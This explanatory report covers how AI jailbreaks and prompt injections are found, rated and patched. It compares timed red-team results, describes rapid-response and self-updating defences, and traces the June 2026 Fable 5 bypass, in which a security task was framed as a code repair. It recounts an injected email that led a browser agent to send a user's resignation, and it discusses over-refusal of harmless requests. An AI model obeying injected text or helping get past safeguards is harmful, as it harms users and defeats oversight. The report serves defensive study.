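| Leading system, 2024–25 | Biological | Universal jailbreak in 10 minutes, using a public attack | UK AI Security Institute |
| Leading system released six months later | Biological | Universal jailbreak in more than 7 hours, using a new attack | UK AI Security Institute |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Cyber | Universal jailbreak in 6 hours | The Decoder; The Star |
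| GPT-5.6, summer 2026 | Cyber | Universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Mainly cyber | No severe jailbreak found by four private teams; new jailbreaks found by OpenAI itself | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Cyber | No evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak | Anthropic |

The September results suggest that the strongest models have become harder to break, though both companies were reporting on their own products. OpenAI has since developed GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's test of that model, described earlier, measured how often it refused harmful requests, not how long a determined attacker would need to break it.

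### Why some safeguards last longer

Safeguards of the same age can differ in strength as much as safeguards from different years. Davies said some companies' latest models took his team about 30 minutes to break, while others' took about five hours. The UK AI Security Institute attributes such gaps mostly to how much effort a company puts into building, testing and deploying its defences. Companies also choose which of their models get the most advanced safeguards. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems.

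Testing only with old attacks can make a weak defence look strong. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that adaptive attacks defeated most of the published defences it examined.

The same model can be much harder to break for some kinds of misuse than for others. Davies described one that took about five hours to break for biological misuse, where the company had concentrated its effort, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. This helps explain why a model can do well in official tests and still appear in embarrassing screenshots within days of its release, since the screenshots often involve subjects that the strongest safeguards don't cover.

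Biology may also be easier to protect, because fewer people have a legitimate reason to ask the most dangerous questions. In cybersecurity, defenders often need the same help as attackers. In OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult examples, GPT-5.6's monitoring caught 94.8% of the high-risk biological cases but only 80.6% of the cyber ones.

Some harmful requests get answered without a jailbreak. The institute found such requests even in subjects that a company had tried to protect. In a test by SecureBio, GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the biological requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It still answered about one in six, although SecureBio had noted in its earlier assessment that such answers vary greatly in risk. But it also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

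Users can strip the safeguards out of open-weight models, so the institute broke these models about as quickly as weakly defended hosted models and much faster than the best-defended ones. Developers can remove some harmful material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The institute saw early evidence that this can work, but it was unclear how precisely developers could remove dangerous knowledge without also losing useful knowledge.

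Some hosted models fall between open-weight models and tightly controlled ones. A company may let customers train a model further on their own data, or use it without some of the surrounding safeguards. Both kinds of access can create weaknesses that are hard to fix.

### Do more capable models resist better?

The evidence so far gives little support to researchers' earlier hope that smarter models would recognise harmful requests, however cleverly disguised.

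The institute compared models' scores on a set of graduate-level science questions with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies said the more capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but nothing in the data resembled the 40-fold difference between the two systems in the institute's timed tests. He attributed that difference to targeted investment.

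Science questions are an imperfect measure of capability, and the institute's report only covers models released up to October 2025, but OpenAI's later results support the same conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol was more capable than GPT-5.5, but in the fixed set of attacks it refused only slightly more of the cyber attacks (59%, compared with 57% for GPT-5.5) and fewer of the attacks involving high-risk biology. The large improvement came with the GPT-6 models, after OpenAI introduced new training methods aimed at preventing jailbreaks.

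In the GPT-6 family, Luna, the fastest and cheapest model, refused 87.5% of the cyber attacks, while the larger Sol refused 79.8%. Luna's scores may be partly due to it refusing more requests in general, including legitimate ones.

A more capable model can even make a system easier to attack. If a company upgrades the main model but keeps a weaker one to monitor it, the main model may understand messages that the monitor can't. The company then has to improve its defences just to keep the same protection.

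### Jailbreaks in circulation

The tests measure how long an expert takes to find a jailbreak. For most people who misuse AI, it probably matters more whether somebody else has already shared one.

The best-known early study is *"Do Anything Now"* by Shen and colleagues, who collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. Sharing gradually moved from web forums and chat groups to sites that collect prompts, and 28 user accounts kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days. The researchers found five prompts that worked about 95% of the time on the ChatGPT models of the day, the oldest of which had been online for more than 240 days.

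Those figures come from a period when hosted models had much weaker safeguards than they do now. A prompt that stayed online for 240 days also didn't necessarily work on every version of a model during that time. But the figures show that public knowledge of a jailbreak didn't always lead to a quick fix.

The institute's 10-minute result is more recent evidence of the same problem, because a known public attack still worked on a leading system. But by September 2026, OpenAI found that previously reported cyber jailbreaks no longer got GPT-6 Astra to produce working exploits on its benchmark. Old jailbreaks are therefore probably much less useful against the best-defended models than they were in 2023, though they may still work on others.

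Public claims about new jailbreaks need checking. SecurityWeek reported that people claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5 soon after Anthropic launched it, and that the company disputed the claim. A screenshot of one prohibited answer doesn't show that the method works across many requests or that the answer was correct.

Any estimate of how long jailbreaks last will also miss the ones that matter most, which attackers keep secret. Companies can easily find and block a jailbreak posted on a public website. A criminal group or a state may use a secret one for months, and nobody else can know how long it has been in use until the company discovers it. Estimates based on published jailbreaks could therefore understate the typical lifetime.

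### Expert hours, calendar time and harm

An expert working full time can do seven hours of work in a day. A hobbyist with the same skill but only 20 minutes a day would need three weeks. A novice might never succeed. Seven experts wouldn't necessarily finish in an hour, because much of the work depends on learning from the previous attempt.

The hours also leave out preparation. By the time of Davies's talk, his team had been attacking models for two years. According to The Star, it also uses its own software to automate some of the work. A team with that experience and software took six hours to get past one more model's safeguards, so a newcomer of equal talent would need extra time to build the tools and learn how safeguards usually work.

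Automated searches widen the gap between effort and calendar time even further. OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100, a type of AI chip, looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. That would take a single chip about 80 years, but a thousand chips could do it in 29 days and 10,000 in about three, if the work divides neatly among them. A wealthy attacker can therefore pay for a much faster search than a hobbyist can, but only if they can send that many requests without losing access to the model.

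Of the five steps of adapting, expert hours mostly measure the time spent understanding a safeguard and building a way past it. Spreading that method could take minutes. Checking that it works may be much harder, because a novice who gets instructions from a model often can't tell whether they're right.

That is one reason a count of successful jailbreaks isn't an estimate of real harm. But jailbreaking doesn't seem to make the answers much worse. The institute found answers from its universal jailbreaks to be nearly as accurate as those from a similarly capable model without safeguards. When OpenAI turned off blocking and applied its best automated jailbreak to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model completed 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the same jailbreak succeeded on 10% of the tasks before OpenAI took further measures against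 it.

A successful jailbreak can give an attacker nearly all of the model's ability on the subjects it unlocks. The harm then depends on how many people try, what they already know, and what else stands in their way. A person who gets instructions for a dangerous experiment still needs materials and laboratory skill. Someone attacking a computer network can often use the model's answer straight away, but may then run into the network's defences.

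## How do AI companies find, fix and test a hole?

A company that patches a safeguard goes through the same five steps as an army responding to a new type of bomb: noticing, understanding, building, spreading and checking. OpenAI and Anthropic have described what they do at most of these steps, but have published little about how long those steps take. Spreading a fix is usually easy for a hosted model, because a change on the company's servers reaches every user. Noticing a jailbreak that monitoring missed is harder, and so is showing that a fix stops more than the one reported attack.

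### Finding the hole

Companies learn about jailbreaks from their own traffic, from outsiders and from attacks they run on themselves.

OpenAI monitors traffic on GPT-5.6 with a fast classifier that picks out messages about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower model that reads those messages and decides whether to block the answer. This monitoring misses any jailbreak that fools both, so OpenAI also runs systems that look for suspicious patterns across many conversations. An account that crosses a risk threshold may get a deeper automated review, and sometimes a person looks at it.

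Layers of safeguards help most when they make different mistakes. Suppose a model and its classifier each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of the requests get past both, but if they miss the same requests, 10% do. For this reason, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6's biology refusals separately from its classifiers.

Outsiders can report holes that a company's monitoring missed, if the company accepts such reports. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks.

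Automated red-teaming lets a company look for holes without waiting for anyone else to find them. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Some programs adjusted a prompt step by step towards a goal, some learned by trial and error, and some used extra computing on each attempt. OpenAI then tried the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which the model may use software tools hundreds of times.

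Long tasks are a demanding test for a jailbreak. If one gets each step past the safeguards 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, it will get through 100 steps in a row only about 37% of the time:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

After further fixes, the success rate of OpenAI's best automated attack fell from 10% of the tasks to zero.

### Judging how serious it is

A company that receives many reports has to decide which to deal with first. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI first checked whether a jailbreak produced forbidden answers to several different requests. If it did, OpenAI ran longer tests such as CyberGym. OpenAI worries less about narrow jailbreaks in cybersecurity, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model.

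Anthropic published a more formal method in July 2026, a draft called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, on which it is working with other companies. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. Output that an expert must sort through to find the useful parts scores lower.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores zero.
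- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, can score zero.

The four scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant three, a level 4 jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a level 1.

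*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two of Anthropic's example ratings. Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack at level 4, and a prompt that gets the model to explain a basic attack found in common tutorials at level 0.

Capability gain matters more than the other axes, because a score of zero there ends the scoring and puts the jailbreak at level 0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model could have found the flaw that month and no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious, because it would have given attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere.

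If a jailbroken model found the same flaw today, the capability gain would be zero, because scanners have improved and all of them now detect it. The jailbreak would therefore drop to level 0, whatever its other scores, even if the technique were widely available online and worked on the first try.

This rule keeps a company from rushing out a patch that wouldn't deny attackers anything. But a jailbreak that gets a model to find an old flaw might also get it to find new ones, so the company should test the jailbreak on harder tasks before closing the report. The rule also makes a company's ratings depend on its competitors' safeguards. If another company releases an equally capable model with weak protection, some jailbreaks of the first company's model get a lower severity rating, even though nobody has fixed them.

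The sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which Anthropic can raise but not lower. It can raise the level if, for example, a narrow technique uncovers a critical new flaw in widely used software, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak works together with another known one. A company could still score a jailbreak too low to begin with, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave think companies have reason to, since a serious jailbreak hurts their reputation. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, and he and Barton-Cooper write that companies listen to its findings but dispute how severe they are. Both still support the draft scale and want other companies to help develop it.

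Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. US government agencies long used those scores to set repair deadlines, though the scores didn't reflect whether attackers were using a flaw or could reach it. The government has since replaced that approach. A jailbreak score could have the same problem, because a technique is far more dangerous against a model that can operate a company's systems than against a customer-service chatbot. Anthropic can partly correct for this by raising a level, but the four axes don't measure what a particular model is connected to.

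### Choosing what to change

A company can restrict the accounts involved, change a written policy, retrain a classifier or retrain the model itself.

Restricting accounts can stop a known attacker without any new engineering. OpenAI can ban an account or remove only its access to advanced biology or cybersecurity functions. When another company's app uses the model, the app can label requests by user, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the app's other users. But restricting an account leaves the hole open, and anyone else who knows the technique can use it. OpenAI calls account enforcement a "coarse tool" because defenders' work can look like an attack.

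Some safeguards follow written instructions, which a company can edit without retraining anything. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to follow a written policy on when to ask the user before taking a risky action, such as making a payment. OpenAI says one advantage of this design is that the policy can be updated quickly. But a new policy works only as well as the model follows it, and loose wording can block harmless requests along with harmful ones.

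Retraining a classifier takes longer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one case that took "several weeks". Staff rewrote the classifier's rules about what to block, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training examples from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. In Anthropic's tests, the system then diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

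That update loosened a safeguard, so it doesn't show how quickly Anthropic can close a hole in an emergency. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked and planned to narrow the block later, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. With this approach, most of the early mistakes are legitimate questions being blocked, and the company has time to learn which requests are safe before allowing them.

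Emergency patches tend to block more harmless requests. The new classifier in the June 2026 patch for Fable 5 stopped the technique it targeted in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but it also flagged more harmless coding requests. Even a small rise in false positives can affect many people. Suppose a model gets a million harmless coding requests a day and 100 that use a new jailbreak. A patch that stops all 100 but wrongly blocks one extra harmless request in a thousand will block 1,000 more harmless requests a day. To soften the effect, Anthropic automatically switches to a weaker model, and OpenAI offers the user a retry with one.

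Retraining the model can remove the weakness at its source, but it can also change behaviour unrelated to the jailbreak. OpenAI's biology tests of three successive models, run without the surrounding classifiers, show how hard it is to reduce both unsafe responses and refusals of harmless requests. GPT-5.4 responded safely to 96.1% of the most severe requests but refused about 30% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only about 1% of the harmless requests, but its rate of safe responses to the most severe ones fell to 94.3%. The models differ in many other ways, so the change isn't due to safety training alone.

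| What the company changes | Likely speed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Fast for a known attacker | Leaves the hole open to everyone else |
| Written policy | Fast for all users | Depends on the model following the text |
| Classifier | Weeks in Anthropic's biology example | Can block more harmless requests |
| The model itself | Probably slowest; no published times | Can change unrelated behaviour |

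These options work well together. A company might restrict the accounts it has caught, tighten the policy text the same day and retrain a classifier over the following weeks. Once the classifier works, the company might relax the policy text.

### Patching from a few examples

The idea that a company could block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing only a few goes back to an experiment by Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024). In *Rapid Response*, they argued that researchers kept announcing strong defences that attackers then broke within hours. They proposed watching for new jailbreaks and reacting quickly, and built a test, RapidResponseBench, to see how well that could work.

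They used six attack strategies. In one, a program reworked a prompt until it succeeded. Others disguised the request or built up to it over several turns. They also prepared variants of each strategy to imitate attackers who change a technique after a patch. The targets were three models of the time, each behind a classifier that checked incoming requests.

A defence got to see between one and a few successful examples of each strategy. A language model then wrote imitations, up to 1,000 per strategy, that used the same trick to ask for different harmful things. The defence learned from these imitations and from ordinary harmless requests. The researchers compared five ways of doing this:

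| Method | Same strategies, after one example of each | Altered variants |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the classifier | Success rate fell more than 240-fold | Fell more than 15-fold |
| Write text patterns that match known attacks | Fell more than 15-fold | Clearly weaker than on the originals |
| Train a simple filter on numerical summaries of the prompts | Smaller fall | Clearly weaker than on the originals |
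| Show the classifier the five most similar known attacks | Smaller fall | Only a little weaker |
| Add protective text to each user's prompt | Smaller fall | Sometimes better than on the originals |

The retrained classifier did best. On average, about four of every 1,000 previously successful attacks of the same kind would still work, compared with about 64 of every 1,000 altered ones.

Most of that success came from the imitations. When the researchers trained the classifier only on the original examples, attacks of both kinds together succeeded 12% of the time, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of imitations. The imitations helped the text patterns and the simple filter less, roughly halving the attacks' success rates. Using a stronger model to write the imitations also helped the classifier, though not consistently.

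All five methods blocked more harmless requests than before. The increase was smallest for the retrained classifier, partly because the researchers set its threshold to keep refusals steady. Before retraining, the classifier had also probably never trained on ordinary requests like those in the test, so some of its improvement may have come from learning what normal users ask.

The results are encouraging for the building step, but they provide little evidence about the steps before and after it. The experiment assumed that somebody would detect a successful jailbreak after it happened. It measured speed in number of examples, not hours. The researchers had also written the altered variants in advance, so no attacker studied the patched classifier to find a way round it. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the patching works might design attacks to exploit it.

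They also point out that patching a hole after it has been found works better against some kinds of harm than others. If an attacker needs weeks of help from a jailbroken model, the company may close the hole before the attacker finishes. But even a fast patch is no use if a single answer is enough to do the damage.

### Defences that update themselves

More recently, researchers have tried to shorten the loop by taking people out of it. In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes new rules after each successful attack, without retraining the model.

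After the model finishes a task, a judge (in the tests, another copy of the same model) reads everything it did. If the judge finds that the model did something harmful, the system writes a short policy describing when it applies, what signs to look for and how to respond. It groups similar policies under a more general one, which may also catch variants nobody has seen yet. Before the next task, the system adds the policies that seem most relevant to the model's instructions.

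The researchers tested it on three open-weight models against two automated attackers, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, that revise their prompts after seeing the model's responses. The table gives the share of harmful requests on which the attacker eventually succeeded. The middle column shows the best result among four defences that didn't learn during the test.

| Model | Attacker | No defence | Best fixed defence | Self-updating defence |
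|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

The self-updating defence beat the best fixed defence in all five tests. Its lead was large on DeepSeek's model, which was the easiest to break, but less than four percentage points in three of the other four tests.

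The new defence also slowed the attacks that still succeeded. In one run of 100 harmful requests against DeepSeek's model, it cut AutoDAN-Turbo's successes from 98 to 10 and raised the median number of rounds needed to succeed from three to 11.5. Many of those 10 successes came early, while the system still had few policies or none.

A separate test measured how much continued learning added. X-Teaming succeeded on 23.4% of requests to an undefended GLM-5.2. That fell to 13.4% when the defence stopped learning after the first 100 requests, and to 9.4% when it kept learning. Most of the benefit therefore came from early learning, though later updates are still worthwhile against attackers who keep changing.

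The system modestly reduced the model's performance on harmless tasks in the tests. On one set of these tasks, policies learned from attacks lowered the model's score from 66.9% to 64.7%, and the model refused 5.1% of the tasks, up from none. When the system kept learning during the harmless tasks, the score fell to 63.1%. Some legitimate tasks included steps that looked harmful out of context. The judge counted them as failures, and the system then wrote policies that blocked similar legitimate tasks.

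A public service would face a worse version of this problem, because attackers could deliberately teach the defence the wrong lessons. Le and colleagues cite research in which planted false experiences corrupted other systems that learn from their own records. A company could have people approve each new policy before it takes effect, but the defence would then adapt more slowly. The system also learns from an attack only after it succeeds, so, like any patch, it can't protect the first victim.

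Other researchers train attacking and defending models against each other. This can build resistance into the model itself, but it requires retraining whenever the attacks or the underlying model change.

### Hidden instructions in web pages

OpenAI has described its full cycle of finding, fixing and testing holes in the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser. The agent can read pages, click and type on a user's behalf. The danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The user is the victim of this attack, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is trying to misuse the model.

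OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how the company looks for these attacks before criminals use them. The company trained a language model to attack the browser agent, rewarding it when an attack worked. This model drafts a hidden instruction and sends it to a simulator, which shows how the agent would react, including its private reasoning. The model then revises the instruction and tries again several times before settling on a final version.

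In one case, it planted an email telling the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email while working on the task and sent the resignation instead. Some attacks took the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that OpenAI had not seen in its human testing or in outside reports.

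OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent, focusing on the attacks the current one failed to resist, and released it to all Atlas users. The attacks also showed where to improve the monitoring and the written instructions around the model. If the company sees criminals using a new technique, it can put that technique through the same process.

OpenAI's attacking program can read the agent's reasoning, which gives it an advantage over outside attackers. OpenAI also expects the program to improve as its models do. But the same progress could help criminals who have access to capable models, and a program trained by one company may miss some attacks that thousands of outsiders would try. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and doesn't expect to solve it completely. It didn't say how often attacks succeeded before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much safer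 the new agent was.

### Checking the fix

A patch may block only the reported wording if the classifier has learned an incidental feature, such as a phrase that appeared in every example. This is probably why the text patterns in RapidResponseBench worked well against the original attacks but much less well against the variants.

OpenAI's drop from 10% to zero on GPT-5.6 applies to only one attack, and the UK AI Security Institute still expected to find jailbreaks in that model similar to the ones it had reported. Attackers can also combine simple public techniques. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that did this and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models tested.

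Even for a single attack, a result of zero depends on how often somebody tried. If an attack fails 100 times in a row, its true success rate could still be about 3%, since an attack that works 3% of the time has nearly a 5% chance of failing that often:

0.97^100 ≈ 0.05

Besides running the usual tests with variations and harmless requests, a thorough check therefore repeats the original attack many times and has people or programs probe the patched system for holes. OpenAI says it runs automated red-teaming continuously after release, which should help find variants of old jailbreaks that the first round of checks missed.

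The testers also need the version that people are using. According to The Decoder, the configuration fault in GPT-5.5 kept the institute from confirming OpenAI's final fix, although the model was already available to the public.

No amount of checking can prove that a model is safe from every jailbreak. Resilient Cyber describes a June 2026 mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the American standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every possible hostile prompt. The proof doesn't cover how long an attacker would need to find a prompt that works, so patches could still make the search much longer.

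### Who publishes times to fix?

No leading AI company appears to publish regular figures on how long it takes to fix a jailbreak. OpenAI says it has a rapid response team and that it reproduces, fixes and retests reported jailbreaks, but doesn't say how long this takes. Anthropic has promised to have staff watch its main reporting channels around the clock and to start deploying first measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, but it set no deadline for finishing the fix.

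The companies have published enough to work out a few durations. Four private teams began attacking GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI says it had dealt with all their findings before launch. Its report on the model is dated 9 July, so no fix took longer than about five weeks, and many may have taken far less. No customers were exposed during that time, and OpenAI could delay the launch until it was ready. The week between SecureBio's findings on a later model and the updated versions also fell before release.

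Google has argued that fixing this kind of problem "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it doesn't run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. RapidResponseBench supports their claim, but only for classifiers and known strategies. Google's view is easier to defend for weaknesses in the model itself, or for requests where attackers and honest users want nearly the same thing.

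Published repair times would help settle the argument. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to report them for each model, along with how many jailbreaks people found and how serious they were. The figures would be useful only if readers knew which events marked the start and end of a repair. A company that counts from the day it confirms a report to the day it installs a patch could look fast even if criminals had already been using the jailbreak for months and the patch stopped only one version of it.

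## How did the Fable 5 patch run from report to release?

The repair with the most complete public timeline is Anthropic's fix to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic launched the model on 9 June, withdrew it on 12 June after the US government restricted who could use it, and brought it back with a new safety classifier on 1 July. Customers were without the model for nearly 19 days. It is unclear how much of that time went into fixing the safeguard, because Anthropic was also negotiating with the government.

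### The safeguards at launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic considers the model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. It gave Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. Everyone else got Fable 5, whose safeguards kept those hacking abilities from the public.

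When Fable's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of sessions never switched models.

Government testers, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test, so a longer test might have found one. CyberScoop pointed out that Anthropic didn't say in its announcement whether testers had found narrower jailbreaks.

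Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks the security group 0DIN already knew about worked on Fable 5 on its first day. By comparison, 91 worked on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7.

Anthropic expected narrow jailbreaks and tried to make them less useful with what it calls a safety margin. It set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as well as those it considered dangerous, and it made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

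In an invented example, a classifier scores each request's danger from 0 to 100, and the company wants to stop every request with a true score of 70 or more. If it blocks scores of 70 and above, a disguise that lowers scores by 20 points will get a dangerous request with a true score of 80 through. If it blocks scores of 40 and above, the disguised request scores 60 and is still blocked. The same disguise would get a request with a true score of 50 through, but that request wasn't dangerous to begin with. The lower threshold also blocks every harmless request from ordinary users that scores between 40 and 70.

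Users noticed that drawback immediately. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?", asked the day after launch, was answered by the weaker model.

Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on the new models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic. Staff could use the records to study new jailbreaks and to spot attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic admitted that the policy had real downsides with customers. But researchers at Amazon found the bypass that led to the shutdown, and there is no sign that the stored records helped.

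### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and was among the first Glasswing partners. Its researchers got past Fable's cyber safeguards within two days of the launch and promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a Fortune account based on interviews with people on several sides.

On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials that had been arranged to discuss another subject. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading company's models. Amazon may not have made the discovery entirely by chance, since *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the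 government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable.

There are conflicting accounts of the next day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an official who said the administration had spent hours early on 12 June trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes, and was given no details of the threat.

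The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence for any foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, to use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, gave the administration's account on 13 June. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks said the government had then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the order once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak.

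A source close to the company denied this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. Outsiders can't tell who is right without a record of the calls. If Sacks is right, Anthropic could probably have avoided the shutdown by promising a quick repair. If the source is right, Anthropic had 90 minutes to respond to a threat that officials hadn't described, although it knew about Amazon's finding.

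According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He also confirmed that other departments hadn't formally reviewed the order, and said the law didn't require them to.

### How serious was the bypass?

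Amazon's researchers had presented a security task as ordinary programming work. Fable refused to examine some code for security flaws but agreed to repair it, which required finding the flaws. An attacker could use knowledge of those flaws to decide where to strike.

Anthropic called the bypass narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, the company said that it had seen the technique find a few minor, known flaws and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic later reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws in tests.

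Unlike the first account, the later one said that Fable had, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, so this gave attackers nothing new. But Anthropic's published list of what its classifiers should block includes developing exploits, so by the company's own rules the safeguard failed on that request.

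The government was concerned about the capabilities of the model behind the safeguard. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models didn't pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. On that view, it is not very reassuring that weaker models could find the same flaws, because a simple rewording that gets past the safeguard for easy flaws might also do so for difficult ones that only Mythos can find. Anthropic's comparison shows that Amazon's examples were harmless, but it can't rule out that possibility.

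Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, reached a similar view after reviewing Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She found the bypass easy but considered what it unlocked to be the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full cyber abilities, but the examples made public show far less than that.

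Officials may have had reasons beyond the jailbreak. Semafor reported that the White House suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, although Anthropic said officials hadn't raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch.

Most of the outside experts who spoke publicly opposed the order. About 100 security professionals signed a letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. They argued that the order took good tools away from defenders and that Mythos-class models weren't uniquely good at finding flaws. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 as the strongest cyber model in the world.

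Support for the government's side came mainly from officials and advisers, though some independent experts shared the doubts about the safeguards. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, commented that Fable's restriction "was bypassed within days" (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*). Someone could accept this criticism of the safeguards and still think the order excessive.

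### The fix

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the company says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the hole, which looks wrong if Anthropic's figure is right. Moussouris also predicted that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders, and that came true. Anthropic warned in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that some routine coding and debugging would go to Opus 4.8 for the time being. Anthropic lists debugging and repairing simple flaws as harmless uses, so the patch blocked work that the classifiers were supposed to allow.

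Anthropic didn't say how many more harmless requests the new classifier stopped. It also gave no figure for altered versions of the technique, the kind of attack that was harder to block in the RapidResponseBench experiment.

Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the safeguards Fable launched with and the patched ones. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong".

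### Where the 19 days went

The public dates set limits on each step but rarely give its length.

| Step | What the dates show | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Amazon had found the bypass by 11 June, two days after launch | When Amazon found it and told Anthropic |
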